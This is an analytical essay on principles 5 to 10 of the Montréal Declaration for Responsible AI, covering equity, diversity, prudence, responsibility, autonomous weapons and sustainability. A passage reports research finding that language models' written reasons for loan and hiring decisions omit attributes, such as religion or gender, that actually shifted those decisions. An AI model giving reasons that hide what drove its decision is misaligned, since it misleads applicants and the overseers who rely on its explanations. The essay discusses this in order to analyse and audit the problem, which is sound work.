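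Raso objects that the Declaration separates human from artificial intelligence and so misses how officials, databases, software and institutions produce decisions together. BOSCO supports her objection, because its answers depend on what an electricity company types in and on the records of other public bodies. If the tax office holds an old income figure, BOSCO can wrongly refuse an application even when its code is flawless and its reasons are clear. Principle 5 covers the system's code and reasons but not the records it receives. Raso would prefer duties for particular people at particular points, such as those who build the databases or train front-line staff. That would be better, because "AIS must" lets each of them assume that someone else is responsible.

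### Learned behaviour and stated reasons

A reader of BOSCO's code could spot a missing rule about widows, because a programmer had to write the rules. The imaginary replacement's code would reveal much less, because it would mainly combine an applicant's data with a long series of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted to fit past decisions. Depending on the weights, the same code could treat widowed pensioners correctly or always refuse them.

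The glossary's entry on training says that a system's performance depends on a model built from data, but 5.3 and 5.5 mention only code. A generous interpretation could include the model's weights, since the glossary defines an algorithm as the operations applied to input data, and the weights are part of those operations. But nobody can read weights the way they read a statute. A regulator who has them can run the system on test cases, changing one fact at a time, and 5.7 supports such testing better than 5.3 or 5.5 does. Publishing the weights is riskier than giving them to a regulator, because a model trained on claimants' files may reveal parts of those files.

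In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons language models give for their decisions can be trusted. They gave seven models from 2025 pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it systematically shifted a model's decisions but the model's written reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

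Every model's decisions had hidden influences. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on a loan application when the researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation. It treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good creditworthiness in the other, without mentioning religion either time. Over 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions.

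The effects were small, between about 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so most decisions stayed the same. Some edits may also have changed more than the intended attribute, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, the result means that an agency cannot satisfy 5.2 just by forwarding the paragraph its system wrote, because the glossary requires reasons that actually "motivate" the decision. The agency also needs outside tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues, whose method found 85 per cent of the hidden preferences they had deliberately planted in a model. They published their code and data for others to use, which is a practical argument for keeping AI research open and accessible to all (5.10).

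### Equity

Principle 6 requires AI systems to contribute to a just and equitable society. Under 6.1, they must not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural, religious or other differences. If officials wrongly rejected widows' applications for years, a model that learns to copy their decisions violates 6.1, even if its engineers had no such prejudice.

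The glossary does not define discrimination, and this omission matters for the loan and hiring results. All the hidden gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. Taken literally, 6.1 forbids these preferences as much as their opposites. A lender might reply that they reduce inequality, as 6.3 requires. That defence would be stronger if the lender had chosen the preference openly and could explain its size. Here nobody chose it, and the applicants it disadvantaged received a different explanation.

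Sub-principle 6.2 requires AIS development to help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. Raso's worry about hierarchies of race and gender stems partly from this list, which mentions neither. The ban in 6.1 on adding to or repeating discrimination addresses most of this worry, but 6.2 goes further by requiring developers to help end domination. A recruitment system that treats equally qualified men and women alike satisfies 6.1, even if nearly all the company's managers remain men. Sub-principle 6.2 would require more only if the men's position counts as a difference of power. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding race and gender to the list.

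Raso extends her complaint about imagined future problems to the Declaration's text, which doesn't address whether some surveillance technologies should be illegal and offers no remedy to people whom a system has already harmed. Its focus on AI also leaves out older software with similar effects. Civio reports that Spanish prisons use a table of risk variables, not updated since 1993, in decisions about temporary release. The table probably isn't an AIS, but prisoners have as much reason to want its results explained as they would if it were.

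Principle 6.3 requires the development of AI systems (AIS) to benefit everyone socially and economically by reducing inequalities and vulnerabilities. This is stricter than requiring that everyone gain. A technology that raised poor households' incomes by 2 per cent and rich households' by 10 per cent would benefit all of them but fail to meet 6.3, because it would increase inequality. Developers have little control over inequality, which also depends on taxes, wages and schools, so in practice 6.3 is mostly a demand on governments.

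Companies have more control over 6.4, which requires acceptable working conditions at every stage from mining through data processing to recycling. A Montréal firm that treats its own programmers well still fails to meet this requirement if it buys data from a contractor who pays people very little to label violent images. The French text requires "decent" conditions, which is better than "acceptable" since it is harder to argue that conditions are decent just because desperate people accepted them.

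### Online activity as labour

Sub-principle 6.5 of the Declaration says that users' digital activity should be recognised as labour that helps algorithms function and creates value. Users give companies useful training data when they correct a translation, rate an answer or click on one search result rather than another. But the sub-principle doesn't specify what recognition involves or whether users should be paid.

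The most direct option would be to pay users individually for their data. Users could also form associations that bargain over payment and the use of their data, as trade unions do over wages. A third option is for a government to impose a levy on companies that profit from users' data and spend the revenue on public services.

One objection is that an activity can create value without being work. People walking past a shop make its location more valuable, but the shopkeeper doesn't owe them wages. Much the same is true of someone sending holiday photos to a friend. The objection is weaker for a user who spends ten minutes correcting a chatbot's mistakes, because a company might otherwise pay someone to do that. Treating all activity as labour also has the strange result that a twelve-year-old watching videos would be a child labourer.

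Companies can also answer that free services already compensate users for their data. This is true of many services, but users didn't negotiate the exchange and usually can't tell what their data is worth. The argument doesn't apply to people who pay for a subscription and also supply data.

A more serious problem with paying individuals is that the amounts would be small. If a company shared 5 billion dollars a year among a billion users, each would get 5 dollars. One person's data is worth little because removing it would hardly change the model, although removing everyone's would ruin it. Users therefore have power only as a group, which favours collective bargaining or a levy.

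Payment could also undermine other principles. If people earn more by revealing more, the poorest have the strongest reason to give up their privacy, and companies have another way to keep users online. Payment could also make data donation (3.7) and open data (6.7) look like unpaid work. A levy avoids most of these problems because nobody's income depends on how much they reveal. It is probably the best way to apply 6.5, though it recognises the value of users' activity more clearly than its status as labour.

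The last two equity rules concern access. Sub-principle 6.6 requires that everyone have guaranteed access to fundamental resources, knowledge and digital tools, so an agency that accepts benefit claims only online fails people without an internet connection. Sub-principle 6.7 supports "commons algorithms" and the open data needed to train them. According to the glossary, digital commons are easy to share and do not wear out with use. If one city publishes a good program for checking benefit claims, another can adapt it without buying its own. But the companies with the most computers may profit most from free data, so openness alone does not guarantee the equity 6.7 is meant to serve.

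### Diversity

Principle 7 requires AIS to be compatible with social and cultural diversity and not to restrict people's choice of lifestyles or experiences. Under 7.1, AIS must not make society more uniform by standardising behaviour and opinions. This covers unintended effects, unlike the ban in 2.2 on imposing a lifestyle.

The loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Two of Google's Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, without citing tone as a reason. If many lenders used such models, applicants would have an incentive to write alike, or to let the same few AI assistants write for them. The experiments are evidence of this incentive, but they do not show that society becomes more uniform as a result. The researchers did not study how applicants respond, and they found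 the effect in only two models and one task. Even if uniformity did increase, 7.1 would be hard to apply to any one developer, since each system might contribute only slightly.

Designers must consider society's social and cultural diversity from the moment they conceive an algorithm (7.2). Civio investigated a skin cancer system trained almost exclusively on images of white people. The system missed one melanoma in three and mistook one harmless mole in five for cancer. If its designers had considered skin colour at the start, they could have collected images of other skin colours, or at least warned doctors about the gap. But 7.2 only requires designers to take diversity "into consideration", so a company might discuss the problem, decide that more images cost too much and claim to have complied.

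The Montreal Declaration requires AI laboratories and companies to be inclusive and reflect the diversity of society (7.3), a standard on which its own drafting team has faced criticism. A diverse team is more likely to notice that a set of photographs includes few dark-skinned patients, but it still needs the money and authority to address the problem. It is also unclear which society a team should reflect if it works in Montréal and sells its product in Lagos.

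Under sub-principle 7.4, AIS must avoid using data to lock individuals into a profile, fix their identity or confine them to a filter bubble, where personalised results cut them off from information that other people see. This applies especially in education, justice and business. For example, if a school's AIS labels a seven-year-old a weak reader and then gives her only easy books, the lack of practice with harder ones may make the prediction come true. Deleting old assessments, or regularly offering her harder books, might prevent this.

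Principle 7.5 prohibits developing or using AIS to limit free expression or the chance to hear diverse opinions. A government filter that hides criticism of ministers clearly violates it. Automated moderation is harder to judge, because 2.5 also calls for designers to contain the spread of lies. Removing a post that gives the wrong election date hardly restricts the exchange of ideas, but removing an argument against compulsory vaccination because it contains one false statistic restricts it much more. Placing a correction beside that argument would satisfy both rules better.

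Finally, each category of service must offer a range of AIS so that de facto monopolies do not form and undermine individual freedoms (7.6). No single company can ensure this, so the duty falls mainly on competition authorities. Even with several suppliers, people may not have much choice. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from five companies. Not every model had every hidden preference, but the preferences on gender and race had the same direction in every model that had them. An applicant disadvantaged by one lender's system could therefore face the same unstated preference at the next.

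## Prudence, responsibility and sustainable development

### Prudence

An AI system whose decisions are fair and well justified can still help someone commit a crime. Principle 8 therefore requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate the harmful consequences of using AI systems "as far as possible" and to take measures to avoid them.

Sub-principle 8.1 calls for mechanisms to limit the harm from dual-use work, meaning research or systems that people can use for good or harm. For example, a bank can use a program that finds security holes to repair its software, but a thief can use the same program to break in. Because 8.1 covers research as well as products, a laboratory should consider misuse before it has a product. The text doesn't specify any mechanisms, but one possibility is a committee that reviews projects at the start.

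Under 8.2, it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. Université de Montréal's French text also requires the danger to be serious. The probability condition is a mistake. Suppose misuse of one model is 90 per cent likely and would injure ten people, while misuse of another is 2 per cent likely and would kill a million. The expected toll is nine injuries from the first and 20,000 deaths from the second, but only the first meets the probability condition. The headline of principle 8 still applies to the second model, so a careful developer would hold it back, but a careless one could cite 8.2 to justify releasing it.

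### Open research and restricted release

Sub-principle 5.10 recommends that AI research remain open and accessible to all, which can conflict with 8.2. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave access only to a consortium called Project Glasswing (*Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, InfoQ, 2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing code. The consortium, which included Amazon Web Services, was to strengthen existing software against such attacks.

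The reading rules handle part of this conflict well, since 5.10 gives way once misuse of a model would probably endanger the public, for example through attacks on hospitals or power grids. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, which let outsiders learn about a system they could not use. Sharing findings while restricting the system partly respects both sub-principles. The restriction is still a loss for research, because independent scientists without access cannot repeat Anthropic's tests or look for dangers the company missed.

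The rules don't help decide who should estimate the danger, who should get access or when the restriction should end. Anthropic decided all of this itself. Giving large technology companies the first chance to repair their software was reasonable, since so many people depend on it, but it also gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. That advantage is hard to reconcile with 6.2, which addresses domination based on differences of knowledge.

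Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards against using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get a version with some safeguards lifted. This graded access fits 5.10 and 8.2 better than a choice between full release and none. But the wording of 8.2 doesn't quite cover it, because 8.2 concerns access to an "algorithm", and a company can let millions of people use a model without publishing how it works.

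### Testing, data and flaws

Before an AIS goes on the market, it must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity, and its developer must test it without endangering people's lives or harming their quality of life, reputation or psychological integrity (8.3). This applies to free products too, so a company may not release a free chatbot to find out whether it is dangerous. The tests must be open to public authorities and stakeholders, which would let outsiders check a judgment like Anthropic's. However, 8.3 doesn't cover a triage system that a hospital builds for its own use, because the system never goes on the market. It is also unclear whether a company that changes its model every few weeks must repeat the tests each time.

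Developers must preempt the misuse of user data and protect the integrity and confidentiality of personal data (8.4). Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the data. A hacker who changes a patient's blood type in a hospital database could endanger her life without revealing any confidential information. Companies can also misuse data themselves, and one that sold its users' private conversations to advertisers would violate 8.4.

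Under 8.5, public institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors should publicly share, worldwide, the errors and flaws they discover. Sub-principle 5.4 already requires reports to the authorities, stakeholders and people affected, but a hospital in Lagos can't learn from a report that stays with a regulator in Quebec. Describing a security flaw publicly before it is repaired, however, also shows attackers how to exploit it. Security researchers commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish once a repair is ready. That practice would satisfy 8.5 without defeating the purpose of 8.2, although 8.5 doesn't specify when to publish.

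### Responsibility

Principle 9 requires that AIS not lessen human responsibility when decisions must be made. Under 9.1, only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions that stem from an AIS's recommendations and for the actions that follow. A bank therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming its software. Read literally, 9.1 would also excuse the bank, since a company is not a human being. The drafters can hardly have intended this, because the company often has the money to repair the damage. The word "recommendations" is a bigger problem, because an AI agent that makes purchases and sends emails by itself recommends nothing. Only the principle's general statement clearly applies to such an agent.

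Sub-principle 9.4 partly fills this gap by holding people responsible for a crime or an offence if they authorise an AIS to commit it or negligently allow it to do so. A manager who tells an agent to steal a competitor's customer list is an easy case. Negligence is harder to judge. A shop owner might give an agent all her passwords, set no limits and never check what it does. A court would normally ask what a careful person would have done, but with a new product there is little established practice to compare her conduct with.

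Sub-principle 9.2 covers decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. The English and French versions lead to different results in practice because the English uses "must" with an exception for time and circumstance, while the French uses "should" without an exception.

The English text is stricter than the French about slow decisions. A benefits agency that takes six weeks to answer a claim has time for an official to decide, so the English "must" applies. Under the French text, the agency could argue that it had another good reason to automate, such as cost. The English text is more lenient about fast decisions. A bank that blocks a card during a suspected fraud may have less than a second to act, which exempts it under the English text. Under the French text, the recommendation still applies and the bank needs to justify departing from it, perhaps by letting the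 customer reach an employee within minutes.

"Circumstance" is the weakest word in the English version. An agency with 200,000 claims and twelve officials could argue that circumstances rule out human decisions, even if it had dismissed its other officials itself. A sensible reading would exclude circumstances that result from an organisation's own cost-cutting.

Both texts also recommend that the human decision be free and informed, but even in English this part has only a "should". An official who approves a refusal after a two-second glance arguably satisfies the English "must", because a human took the final decision. But that decision is not informed, and it is hardly free if the official has to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it. It would have been better to apply the "must" to the informed decision, because approval without thought does not protect the claimant.

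### The decision to kill

Under 9.3, human beings must always make the decision to kill, and nobody may transfer responsibility for it to an AIS. Unlike the English text of 9.2, this rule has no exception for weapons that must react quickly.

Governments have not agreed on anything so strict. On 21 November 2026, UN talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether future rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but better than it might have been, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*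 (2026).

The negotiators also face the question of when somebody makes the decision to kill, which 9.3 doesn't answer. Suppose a commander sends a drone over ten square kilometres for three hours with orders to destroy any tank it finds. The commander has decided that people will die, but the drone selects which tank crew. The commander's order satisfies a loose reading of 9.3, but a strict reading requires a person to approve each attack.

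The draft rules from the UN group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are closer to the loose reading. The group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of the target, so the drone would be one. Rather than ban it outright, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on the types of target, area, duration and number of attacks. Its statement that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" agrees with 9.3.

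The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that the weapons had humanitarian advantages. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon.

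The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted much tighter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the experts' July draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It proposed banning these and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ban would protect soldiers whose surrender a machine might not recognise. But tanks and warships have crews, so even the ICRC's rules would permit some killing that a strict reading of 9.3 forbids.

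The strict reading is easier to check, because investigators can ask who approved each attack. Its military disadvantage is that approval requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Russia's humanitarian argument, even if correct, would not settle the matter, since 9.3 concerns who decides to kill, not how many people die.

### Blame for a reliable system

Under principle 9.5, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used an AI system for harm it causes if the system has proven reliable and was used as intended. This is sensible for a good system. For example, the designers of a screening program that detects 98 of every 100 tumours may have done nothing wrong, even though the program misses two.

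The problem is the glossary's definition of reliability as a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent. By this definition, a medical program that is right 51 times in 100 is reliable. If doctors use it as intended, then under 9.5 neither they nor the developers are to blame for its 49 errors.

The glossary describes this range as "strictly superior to chance", which is reasonable only when there are two equally likely outcomes. Otherwise, the best score possible without examining the individual case can be far from 50 per cent.

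| Task | Best score without examining the case | How a 51% system compares |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely outcomes | 50% | Slightly better |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 25% | Much better |
| A disease that 1 patient in 100 has | 99% | Much worse |

If a disease affects one patient in 100, calling every patient healthy is correct 99 per cent of the time. Under the Declaration's glossary, this method would count as highly reliable, although it would never identify a sick patient. The definition can also be too strict. When there are four possible outcomes, a system that is right 40 per cent of the time does much better than chance but still counts as unreliable.

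Other parts of the text reduce this problem. A developer that sold the 51 per cent program would probably breach 8.3, which requires "strict" reliability. The glossary entry also first describes a reliable system as one that performs its task in the expected way, and patients do not expect a cancer test to be wrong half the time. A coherent interpretation would rely on that sentence and ignore the percentages. It would be simpler to delete the percentages and let the standard depend on the task.

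Where 9.5 rightly removes blame, the injured person may still deserve compensation. The French text refers to "faute" (fault), and a legal system can require payment without finding anyone at fault. Quebec's public insurer compensates people injured in road accidents regardless of who caused them. A similar fund for AI, financed by developers and users, would fit 4.6, on sharing risks. But 9.5 does not create such a fund or require anyone to pay, so a patient harmed by a reliable system could receive no compensation.

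It is also hard to reconcile 9.1, which places responsibility on human beings, with 9.5, under which there may be nobody to blame. The two are compatible if being responsible means having to explain what happened and put it right, which a person can do without being to blame. The glossary does not define responsibility, so this is only one interpretation.

### How organisations apply the principles

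Organisations that signed the Declaration interpret responsibility differently. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), Alexandre Bretel contacted nearly 150 of them and conducted about ten interviews. One organisation wanted the user and the supplier of an AI system to share responsibility. Another thought that designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms, but its own engineers had delegated responsibility to an ethicist. A third linked responsibility to democratic governance, in which each person has one vote regardless of how much capital they have invested.

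Bretel found that respondents often treated responsibility as a synonym for ethics. Many signatories had little connection with computing and read the whole Declaration as a general code of ethics. Bretel concluded that the Declaration's concepts did not need updating, even after the arrival of generative AI, although the accompanying recommendations might. But he also wanted a more precise definition of responsibility, partly to make it clearer who would cover any damage. This somewhat weakens his conclusion about the concepts, since one that its supporters confuse with ethics in general arguably does need work.

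The study is useful for showing the range of interpretations, but it cannot show how common each one is. Fewer than one in ten of the organisations contacted gave an interview, and those that did were probably more interested in the Declaration than the rest. They were also describing their own conduct. Dilhac, who had led the Declaration's development, was one of Bretel's supervisors, and the Université de Montréal helped fund the work. The findings may still be correct, but the conclusion that the concepts need no update would be more convincing if it came from an independent team.

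The second account is less favourable, although it too comes from someone close to the project. *Action IA* (2024), the summary of an industry event in Montréal, covers a talk by Antoine Congost, who had worked on putting the Declaration into practice. Congost reported that most signatories still found it relevant but few had noticed changes inside their organisations. Some considered the principles too theoretical, and Congost also reported a perceived conflict between ethics and competitiveness. Signing also helped organisations' reputations and made it easier to attract staff and funding, which gives them a reason to sign even if they change nothing.

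Researchers and a Montréal hospital have built guides and assessment tools based on the principles. EmoScienS makes software that reads users' emotions from their faces. Its co-founder says the company used the Declaration during design and decided to store no images and to show the results only to the user. These are the kind of design choices that 3.2 and 3.6 call for, and an outsider could check them.

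### Sustainable development

Principle 10 requires people to develop and use AIS in a way that ensures "a strong environmental sustainability of the planet". Under weak sustainability, a society may use up natural resources if it replaces them with artificial capital of equal value. It could drain a wetland that cleans its water and build a treatment plant instead. Under strong sustainability, the plant does not make up for the wetland. The glossary's definition also requires resource use and pollution to be compatible with planetary limits, the rate at which ecosystems renew themselves and a stable climate.

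The four sub-principles cover AI equipment from resource extraction to disposal. Hardware and data centres must aim for the greatest energy efficiency and mitigate greenhouse gas emissions over their whole life cycle (10.1). The French version requires them to minimise emissions, which is a higher standard, since a 1 per cent cut would mitigate emissions but hardly minimise them. Equipment must also generate as little electronic waste as possible, with provision for maintenance, repair and recycling (10.2), and do the least possible harm to ecosystems and biodiversity, especially during extraction and disposal (10.3). Public and private actors must support environmentally responsible AI to reduce waste and pollution and build sustainable supply chains (10.4).

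These duties can conflict. Replacing chips every two years with more efficient ones may save electricity, the aim of 10.1, while producing more of the waste that 10.2 is meant to reduce. A company would have to compare the energy saved with the energy and materials needed to make the new chips. The first three sub-principles concern equipment, so they barely apply to a developer's choice to use an enormous model for a task that a small one could do. Only the headline, which covers the use of AIS, clearly applies to that choice.

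A more basic problem is that efficiency concerns the energy needed for each task, whereas planetary limits concern the total. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts and engineers halve the energy needed for each answer. If cheaper answers lead people to ask three times as many questions, the centre will need 150 megawatts (100 × ½ × 3), 50% more than before, even though the company has followed the efficiency rule in 10.1.

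The glossary calls this the rebound effect and defines it as an increase in use that more than cancels the gain in efficiency, though economists usually apply the term to smaller increases as well. The drafters clearly knew about the problem, but none of the four sub-principles mentions it. Signatories in Bretel's study raised a related concern about the energy used to train large models and run AI, for example in self-driving vehicles.

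Efficiency duties therefore cannot guarantee that AI stays within the limit set in the principle's headline. That would take a cap on total emissions and resource use, and no single developer can work out its fair share of what the planet can sustain. Governments could set caps and divide them among industries, but sub-principle 10.4 only requires public actors to "support" responsible development, which a government could do with a small grant.

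A developer might reply that AI also reduces emissions elsewhere, a benefit that the preamble mentions. If software cuts a steelworks' emissions by more than the data centre running it emits, total emissions fall, and strong sustainability allows that comparison. The developer would need to show that the steelworks would not have made the cuts anyway. The comparison also works only for emissions, because cutting emissions at a steelworks cannot replace a species that a mine has wiped out.
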